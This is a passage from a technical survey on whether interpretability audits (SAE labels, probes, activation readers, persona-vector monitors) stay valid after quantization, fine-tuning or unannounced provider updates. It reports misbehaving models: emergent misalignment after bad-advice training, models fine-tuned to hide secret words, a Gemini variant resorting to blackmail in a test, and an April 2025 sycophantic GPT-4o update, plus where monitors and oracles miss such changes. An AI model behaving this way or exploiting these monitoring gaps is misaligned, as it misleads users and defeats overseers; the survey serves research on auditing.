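Quantization looks safe for most probes, but it can do more harm to the labels in a dictionary. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied one fixed SAE to Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding its weights. For each latent, the measure of survival is the correlation between its strengths on the same tokens $t$:

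$$c_i = \mathrm{corr}_t\left(f_i^{\mathrm{old}}(t),\, f_i^{\mathrm{new}}(t)\right)$$

A latent survives if $c_i$ is above 0.9. The table compares survival with the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Duan measured perplexity both on separate short blocks of text and with a longer sliding window.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity, short blocks | Perplexity, sliding window | Latents that survive |
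|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99% |
| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51% |
| 5 | +17.7% | not measured | 28% |
| 4 | +46.1% | not measured | 12% |

At 7 bits, the model's predictions improved while almost a fifth of the latents failed the test. A developer who looked only at perplexity would see no reason to recheck the labels. But the unrounded model had a perplexity of 459 on short blocks and 46 with the sliding window, both high for a model of this kind, so the improvement may be weak evidence of how well the rounded model handles ordinary text. The finding that fewer latents survived is more reliable, and Pythia-70M showed a similar fall.

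Most of the affected latents were weakened rather than lost. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5. Latents with weaker peak activations were less likely to survive. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter with the weakest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the strongest. Four statistics from the original model predicted survival with an AUC of 0.97, so an auditor could decide which labels to recheck before the model is quantized.

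These figures look much worse than the earlier results for probes, which barely changed even in a 4-bit format. One reason is that Duan rounded the weights in the simplest way, and the methods developers normally use preserve more of the model. The test for latents is also stricter, because a latent's activation strengths across tokens must follow nearly the same pattern as before. A probe only has to rank one group of prompts above another, and it can average out small errors over thousands of coordinates.

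Duan did not test whether blurred latents would change the result of an audit. The figures cover only latents that fired on more than one token in a thousand, which was fewer than half of the latents in Gemma's dictionary. Within that group, rarer latents were no more fragile once their strength was taken into account. A latent for deception or for recognising a test may fire far less often, so checking whether it survives quantization would require a separate experiment on texts that activate it.

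## Carrying labels over to the new model

Duan repaired old probes by mapping the new model's activations onto the old model's. This is called realignment, and it can also carry over directions and whole dictionaries. It can work even when a company replaces a model with one from another family, where an old probe might not otherwise run at all. Realignment works well for labels that depend only on the input text, such as "harmful request", if the auditor fits the map on similar text. It is much less reliable for labels that depend on the model's own behaviour.

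### Fitting the map

The auditor runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, saves one activation per prompt from each, and subtracts each model's average. Let the rows of $X$ be the old activations and the rows of $Y$ the new ones. Ridge regression, a form of least squares, finds the matrix

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

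The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps $W$ small so that the map doesn't fit noise, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares. An old direction $d$ becomes $dW$ in the new model, rescaled to the length of $d$. For a probe, the map can instead go from the new model's activations to the old model's, as in Duan's repair. An auditor who saved the old activations for a fixed set of prompts can fit the map without the old model's weights.

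If the update swapped the two coordinates in the toy dictionary, (3, 4) became (4, 3) and "French text" wrongly read 1. A map fitted on varied prompts swaps them back, and the three labels again read 0, 0 and 5. But if every prompt came from a pleased user and the old activations varied only along (0.6, 0.8), the least-squares fit captures only the change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). With a very small $\lambda$, the fitted map sends the "French text" direction, (1, 0), to (0.48, 0.36), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6), the new direction for "user pleased".

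### Controls

A carried label that seems to work shows little without controls, because almost any other direction might have the same effect. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Syed in which directions carried between model families changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

| Control | What it means if the control works too |
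|---|---|
| Fit the map after shuffling which new activation goes with which old one | The result doesn't depend on how the models correspond |
| Use a random direction in the new model | Any push of that size changes the behaviour |
| Send a random old direction through the map | The map turns unrelated directions into effective ones |
| Apply the old probe without a map | The update didn't make a map necessary |

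A probe or direction built from labels in the new model provides the standard for comparison.

### The text matters more than the models

Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as the old model for every other, which gave 110 pairs (100 for refusal, because one model hardly refused anything). They built a refusal direction in the old model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, carried it over, and added it to the new model's activations on harmless prompts. They also carried a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The measure was recovery,

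$$R = \frac{E_{\mathrm{carried}} - E_{\mathrm{none}}}{E_{\mathrm{own}} - E_{\mathrm{none}}}$$

where $E$ is the refusal rate or accuracy with the carried direction, with no direction, and with the new model's own direction. A negative value means that the carried direction did worse than no direction. TruthfulQA and ARC are two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | TruthfulQA | ARC |
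|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| The same, plus text of the relevant kind | 102% | 98% | 88% |
| The same, plus similar text from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| 600 school mathematics problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| Control: random old direction, first map | 0% | −3% | −149% |

For refusal, the relevant text was 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, but 16 of each were enough to reach 102%. When a user asked Llama 3.1 70B for three jobs related to programming, a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B had no visible effect with the first map but made Llama refuse with the second. The 102% comes from a single steering strength per model, so it doesn't show that carried directions are better than a model's own. Over the full range of strengths, the first map recovered 67% and the second 95%.

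To explain the difference, Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score, which measures how much of a direction $d$ the mapping text covers:

$$c = \frac{\lVert dS \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

The score is near 1 if the old activations vary strongly along $d$ and 0 if they don't vary along it at all. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the expected angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the new model's own satisfies

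$$\sin\theta \le \kappa \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the direction and the pair of models. In the toy example, "French text" has a coverage of 0.6 and $\kappa$ is 1, so the sine can be at most 0.8. The true new direction is (0, 1), which is 53 degrees from the carried one, exactly at the limit.

In the refusal experiments, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. An auditor can compute the coverage score for each label without any labels from the new model. The text has to match the form of input the direction responds to, as well as the topic. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC but recovered only 16% on ARC, because the direction responds to a question followed by a candidate answer and these were questions alone.

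For refusal, the extra prompts are only loosely "unlabelled", because someone had to choose harmful and harmless instructions. A direction built in the new model from 16 instructions of each kind recovers 97% without any map. Carrying labels over saved more work for correctness, since a method that used only the new model's unlabelled activations failed on ARC.

### A closer fit can make transfer worse

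A map can predict the other model's activations less accurately and still carry labels over better. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted maps between six models from four families, 30 pairs in all, on 600 neutral sentences. The simplest map, orthogonal Procrustes, minimises prediction error using only rotations and reflections, so it can't stretch or shrink any direction it covers. Five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, predicted activations more closely, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for Procrustes. But probes carried over by Procrustes had a median AUC of 0.88 over four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the flexible maps.

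Ridge regression can change a concept's direction when mapping it to the new model, because it shrinks some directions more than others. If the mapping text has a total squared variation of $s$ along a direction, a regression with penalty $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the concept's component along it. With $\lambda = 10$, a direction with $s = 100$ keeps 91%, while one with $s = 1$ keeps 9%. A concept that lies equally along both would turn by 39 degrees. Shrinking the directions with little variation lowers the prediction error because they contribute little to the activations, but a concept may depend on them. In Alpman and Altun's data, a quarter of the directions held 97% of the variation in neutral text. About 20% of the squared length of the models' own truthfulness probes lay outside that quarter, as did about 40% for probes on a mathematics task.

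This fits the coverage result, since both concern directions along which the mapping text hardly varies. Increasing the neutral text from 600 to 20,000 sentences raised the rotation's median AUC only from 0.882 to 0.891, while using 600 unlabelled prompts from each task's own domain raised it to 0.902. The kind of probe also mattered on XSTest, where carried-over difference-of-averages probes reached 0.97, compared with 0.91 for probes tuned for accuracy on the old model.

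The alarm threshold doesn't transfer so easily. When Alpman and Altun set it for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset, the carried probe raised false alarms on 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. The new model's own probe raised them on 27%, so most of the extra false alarms came from the change of prompts. With a threshold set on other safe prompts from XSTest, the carried probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the new model's own probe.

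A probe trained directly on the new model needs few labels to match a carried one. It took at most four labelled prompts on XSTest and 57 on the mathematics task. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend refitting the probe whenever the old labelled texts are available. Carrying a probe over is mainly useful when those texts have been deleted, are confidential or belong to another company.

### Anchors instead of a map

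Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. Their relative representations describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, the anchors. For a text $x$ and anchor $a_j$,

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(a_j) \rVert}\right)$$

where $g$ joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector. If an update rotated every activation in the same way, none of the angles would change. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers whatever its width or depth, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. The auditor has to run only the anchors through the new model beforehand.

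One test used probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Probes trained on a model's own angles had an AUC of 0.818. Probes carried over from other models averaged 0.752. When Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that had transferred best among the other models, the average rose to 0.780, about the same as the 0.779 for ordinary probes trained directly on the new model's activations. But on GPT-OSS-20B the carried probe scored 0.524, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. An auditor without labels from the new model would struggle to notice this kind of failure.

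Bakker and Louizos also report that these probes withstand fine-tuning and quantization better than ordinary ones. But in Alpman and Altun's comparison between different models, the rotation scored 0.11 to 0.19 AUC higher than relative representations, depending on the type of probe.

### Carrying a whole dictionary

Labels from an SAE are harder to carry over, because there may be thousands of them and refitting each one is impractical. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred whole SAEs between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained two linear maps with offsets, one from the small model's activations to the large model's and one back, and penalized round trips that failed to return the original activation. An activation from the large model is mapped to the small model, passed through the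 small model's SAE, and mapped back. Combining the maps with the SAE's weights gives a new SAE for the large model, in which every latent keeps its number and label.

The transferred dictionary was poor before further training, leaving as much as 42% of the variation in Gemma 2 9B's activations unexplained. One cause is that a dictionary from a model with shorter activation vectors can cover only part of the larger model's space. The transferred dictionary was still a good starting point for training, and in Pythia it cut the computation needed for a good sparse autoencoder (SAE) by 30 to 50%.

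Some labels transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues separated latents that respond to sentence structure from those that respond to meaning by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Goal readings rely on latents for meaning, so an auditor couldn't tell from a good average whether the label "user pleased" was still valid.

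### Readers that put activations into words

Some tools replace a fixed list of labels with a trained reader, a language model that takes activations as input and describes them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders write free-form descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains readers to answer questions such as "What is the secret word?" An auditor would like to train one reader on the original model and use it on every fine-tuned version.

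A common test uses models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word is in the fine-tuned weights but not in the prompt, so an oracle can't succeed by repeating the text. On 20 such versions of Gemma 2 9B, an oracle trained only on the original model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong without expressing doubt, and that ordinary post-training changes a model in more ways than their narrow fine-tuning did.

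*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied unchanged readers, as a control, to 12 models that were each fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". On text that was identical for all three words, the readers' descriptions included the model's own word at 12 to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The descriptions therefore depended on what fine-tuning had changed.

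How much accuracy a reader (the network that describes activations in words) loses on a new model depends on how far the activations have moved. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a second network to rebuild each activation from its description and measured the share of the variation it recovered. For lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma 3 models, this share rose or fell only slightly. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word, so testing only on ordinary text would miss most of the loss. The reader for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a related model that was pre-trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens.

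Retraining the reader on the updated model can make it worse at detecting concepts that model has learned to hide. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an activation oracle to read each one. When the models had been fine-tuned to give hints, with no ordinary chat data, the original oracle named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it in 71%, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word named it in only 35%. When the models had been trained to refuse outright, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

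The retrained oracle still had the information. A linear probe could identify the hidden word from the oracle's activations, and undoing the retraining in layers 18 to 23 made the oracle more likely to say the word. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training example because it doesn't help answer any particular question. Refitting is usually the best way to repair a probe, but an auditor who retrains a reader should keep the original and compare the two.

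Adapters let other models use an existing reader without retraining it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used them to connect other models to the reader for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier identified behavioural properties from the reader's descriptions with 84.9 to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for Qwen itself. However, an adapter is also a learned map, so it has the same limits as other learned maps.

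### When the map supplies the old label

A map translates the new model's activations into the old model's features, so it can't label a feature that the old model lacked. In the toy example, the map swaps the two coordinates, which leaves the new feature "this is a test" at (−3, −3), and the old dictionary still mislabels it "medical question".

A map can also make a label seem valid when it is no longer true. A map from new activations to old ones learns to predict what the old model would have computed for the same text and, like a refitted probe, can use anything in the new activation that helps. Suppose the old "user pleased" feature fired whenever the user wrote "thank you". After the update, the new model no longer represents whether the user is pleased, but it still represents the words "thank you". The map can turn that representation into the old direction, so the "user pleased"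 reading would be as strong as before and the probe's AUC would not fall.

No experiment has directly tested carrying labels over between successive checkpoints. The closest evidence is Alpman and Altun's test on sycophancy, which labelled each prompt by whether the model changed its answer to match the user's opinion. Difference-of-averages probes trained on the new model had an AUC of 0.78, and those carried over from the old model had 0.71. Over all prompts, about two thirds of this drop came from errors in the carried direction. But on one subset of prompts shared by both models, 98% of the drop arose because the two models changed their answers on different prompts. Their agreement on that subset was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The carried direction predicted the old model's labels nearly as well as the new model's own direction did, but those labels were often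 wrong for the new model.

The test covered only 32 claims and four models, but the problem applies to any label for a model's behaviour or goals. Adding unlabelled prompts can't fix it, because they contain no information about how the new model behaves. Before relying on a carried-over label, an auditor should run the new model on a few dozen relevant prompts, label each prompt by what the model does, and check the carried-over probe against those labels.

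## When the concept survives but the model uses it differently

An update can make a conclusion about a model's goals wrong even if the feature label it was based on is still correct. For example, a model might have a feature for "the user will be displeased". When a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, this feature makes the original model more likely to give an honest warning, but after fine-tuning it makes the model more likely to flatter the user. The feature still fires on the same inputs and points in the same direction, so its label is still correct. But an auditor who relied on the old conclusion would report that the model tells users unwelcome truths, when it now hides them.

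Let $f$ be the feature's strength and $g$ the effect of one unit of it on the log-odds of flattery over a warning. If nothing else affects the answer,

$$P(\text{flattery}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-fg}}$$

With $f = 1.5$, changing $g$ from −2 to 2 raises the probability of flattery from 5% to 95%. A probe measures only $f$, while a goal reading also depends on $g$.

### Testing what a feature does

Three kinds of intervention, each run on both checkpoints, give evidence about $g$.

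The first is steering. In the example, adding half a unit of the feature lowers the log-odds of flattery by 1 in the old model and raises them by 1 in the new one. This shows how later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use, since strong steering can create activations that never occur naturally. The auditor has to scale the steering to each checkpoint's typical activation length and compare its effect with that of steering along random directions.

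Ablation removes the feature by replacing the activation $x$ with $x - (x \cdot d)\,d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In the example, this sets $f$ to zero and moves the probability of flattery to 50% in both models, from 5% in the old one and 95% in the new one. This change shows that the answer depended on the removed direction for those prompts. If ablation doesn't change the probability, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may have compensated.

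Swapping, also called activation patching, runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other. The recipient's remaining layers then produce the answer. Swapping all the activations at one layer of the example model gives these log-odds of flattery:

| | Old later layers | New later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Old activations | −3 | 3 |
| New activations | −3 | 3 |

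The answer depends only on the later layers, so the readout has changed. If the update had instead changed when the feature fires, the answer would depend on the activations. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to test whether changed later layers also work with the base model's activations. If $S$ is the score for a combination of activations and later layers, the comparison is

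$$\left[S(\text{new}, \text{new}) - S(\text{new}, \text{old})\right] - \left[S(\text{old}, \text{new}) - S(\text{old}, \text{old})\right]$$

It is zero here because the new layers have the same effect with either model's activations. A large value would mean the later change depends on an earlier one.

To locate a change, researchers need to swap activations in both directions between the old and new models. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) inserted older checkpoints' activations into the middle layers of fine-tuned models, and the models often went back to their older behaviour. The update may have changed only the layers before the swap, or the later layers may have been unable to overcome the old activations. To tell which, a researcher also has to test whether the new activations produce the new behaviour in the old model. Some behaviours took many more fine-tuned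 layers to produce in the old model than to remove from the fine-tuned one.

Swaps can also be inconclusive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found no sign that post-training had changed how a model encodes the carried digit in arithmetic. But the test used only 15 problems, and the mechanism could have been spread over more tokens or layers than the swap covered.

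### Answers that do not follow the representation

Laubrock combined probes and swaps to study six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper segment or textbook summary. In the other, they judged negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives results for two models, with Laubrock's sensitivity scores converted to AUC. For the models' answers, AUC measures how well their preference for one answer word over the other ranks the texts. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is partly reversed.

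| Task | Model | Probe | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | At least 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Author of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | At least 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning made the answers worse on one task and much better on the other, although probes could recover the right answer throughout. The negated statements are the clearer case, because the models may not have a single "AI wrote this" feature. For authorship, a classifier using only word frequencies did about as well as the probes, and probes trained on newspaper segments ranked the chat messages the wrong way round.

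To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between Apertus checkpoints at layer 16 of 32. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the textbook summary left its AUC at 0.62, but giving it those for the question and answer cue after the summary lowered its AUC to 0.38. In the other direction, the base model's activations for the question and cue raised the fine-tuned model's AUC from 0.49 to 0.61. By the middle of the network, therefore, the checkpoints differed in how they used the text to answer the question. The 0.38 is lower than either original model's score, so a swap can also have effects beyond transferring one model's behavior to the other.

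Fine-tuning sometimes changed how the model represented the text. When Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's activations for the summaries into the base model, they transferred 22 to 46% of the difference in the lower layers of Apertus. For negated statements, the activations for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 of OLMo 2, but at most 23% at any layer of Apertus. So two models can improve in the same way for different internal reasons.

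Probes trained on one checkpoint transferred well to the other on the text, but less well at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. On the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 in $d'$, the separation between the two groups. Many of these probes were so close to perfect that a small loss would not show, but on the short chat messages, which were harder, the largest loss was only 0.16. At the last token, the average loss for authorship was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. An auditor who tests a frozen probe only on the user's text could miss this change.

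A small amount of training can determine how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. Adding the judgments raised the AUC of the model's answers from 0.48 to 0.94 on newspaper segments but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.34 on chat messages. A probe could still read the authorship of the chat messages almost as well as in the base model. The answers had come to follow cues that indicate an AI author in news articles but a human author in chats.

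### Refusal computed in different ways

Models trained with different methods can also produce the same behaviour through different internal computations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

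In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. An auditor who labelled a refusal direction in one version would therefore have to check the label again in the others, even though the developer intended the same behaviour from all of them.

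The components that affected refusal also varied with the training method. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the strongest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, at −0.33, where negative values mean the component suppresses refusal. After ORPO, its effect was only −0.15. After training with reasoning, the feed-forward block in layer 31 had the strongest effect, at +0.90. In Qwen, the block in layer 31 suppressed refusal after training with reasoning (−0.36), while blocks in the top layers promoted it after the other two methods.

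Steering towards refusal also had different effects depending on how Gemma was trained. In the version trained with reasoning, it cut the success rate of attacks by 18.8 percentage points when applied to the layers where the refusal direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points when applied to the layers with the strongest causal effect on refusal. In the version given ordinary fine-tuning, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. Steering a single attention head in this second version achieved little, probably because many heads had similar effects and the others compensated.

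Some of these differences may come from the data or from chance. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. They fine-tuned every model with the same seed, and the ranking of Gemma's components was unstable for ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO. The differences between training with and without reasoning are better supported, because several appeared in all three models.

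### Old persona features and new misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a clear case of narrow training changing how a model uses features it already has. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by training on bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

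To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the activations of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the chat model before and after the bad-advice training on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most. They steered with each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which fires in ordinary documents on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

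The original GPT-4o could therefore already behave badly when this feature was active, and training mainly changed when the feature became active. It had fired on villains' words, and after training it also fired when the model answered ordinary questions. The label "quotes from morally questionable characters" would still fit the old documents, but an auditor relying on it would not learn that the model had started to act like one of those characters. "Misaligned" is also too broad a label for the feature's effect, since steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

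The latent's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. It was easy to reverse, since 35 training steps on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% and 35 steps on good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. A reading of the model's persona made before such a short update could be wrong after it.

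Training on bad advice also weakens useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked for latents that became less active after this training. The latent whose activity fell most was normally strongest on the marker that begins each assistant message, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. But many of the latents that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. An auditor who tested such a latent only by suppressing it in the original model could wrongly conclude that it did not matter.

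Wang and colleagues note that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it, and because the fine-tuning was brief.

### Following personas through training

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a named trait instead of a dictionary. The researcher prompts the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in some answers and avoid it in others, and a second model checks that the answers do so. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Researchers use these vectors to steer models, detect personality changes during fine-tuning and find training data that might cause those changes.

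Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour through the training of OLMo 3 7B. They could extract the first vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, or more than ten billion tokens. These had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. So being able to steer with an old vector is weak evidence that the direction has stayed the same.

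A single persona vector can be sensitive to danger without being specific to it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, therefore used seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found these once in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before fine-tuning, and then kept them fixed. At checkpoint $k$, the change along trait $t$ is

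$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0) \cdot d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the trait's direction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation at the end of 115 neutral prompts. A separate model learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes, using fine-tuning runs whose behaviour had already been measured. It raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%.

On 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning datasets it had not been trained on, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered. The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, its first alarm came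 before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

A control experiment fine-tuned the models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far in the trait space as training on the dangerous ones, yet every model trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time. The monitor made few errors here too, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. A large movement along labelled directions therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become dangerous.

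The learned link between traits and behaviour can become inaccurate even if the trait directions are still useful. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA adapters to models with all their weights fine-tuned, AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. A monitor transferred to Qwen2.5 14B without recalibration missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning. The seven traits also mostly moved together, with one combined direction accounting for 78.6% of the variation between runs, so a fall in the "corrigibility" score alone is weak evidence that the model has become less willing to accept correction.

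### Which training stage needs a new reading

For Google's Gemini models, the most important time to take a new reading may be just after supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. The production models had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers do not extend the claim to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

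Preference training matters more in some other models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering OLMo 3 towards evil or sycophantic behaviour became less effective mainly at this stage, with little further loss during the final round of reinforcement learning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that preference training reduced refusals of unsafe requests by about 7 to 9 percentage points on average. Even for Gemini, similar scores do not show that the internal computation stayed the same. An auditor who reads a model's goals after supervised fine-tuning should still repeat the intervention tests on the final model.

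A new goal reading can still be necessary when we know what a developer removed from the fine-tuning data. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example answers, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used OLMo's original answers instead. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on just the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date was enough to remove the doubts about the year, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Switching to a different model to write the example answers can therefore be a reason to repeat a goal reading, even if the prompts stay the same.

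## Unannounced changes to deployed models and the expiry of audits

An auditor can run the tests described so far only after learning that a model has changed, and most of them require the checkpoints from before and after the change. People who use a commercial model usually aren't told about changes and don't have the weights. They send requests to an identifier, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, through the provider's API (the interface other programs use to access the model). The provider decides which model answers and how it runs, so an audit can expire without anyone outside the company noticing.

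### How a model changes behind its name

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model behind an identifier stays the same but the provider serves it differently, for instance with new software, a new safety filter or new default settings. In product drift, the provider puts another model behind the identifier or removes the model. New weights under an old name are best treated as product drift, because nothing an auditor learned about the old weights can be assumed to hold for the new ones. Quantization is a borderline case, because it alters the weights of what the provider regards as the same model.

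Some model identifiers are aliases, which the provider points to newer models over time. Others are pinned, meaning the provider intends them to keep returning one fixed version. Of the six firms whose documents Facchini examined, four offer pinned versions. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that its pinned versions will stay the same, though the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can change the same model's output.

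The best-known early evidence of drift is a 2023 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large differences in how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions. The comparison showed how much a product can change in three months, but not that a pinned model had changed.

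### Changes that providers have described

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that changed the trait an auditor might try to read from a "user pleased" feature. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

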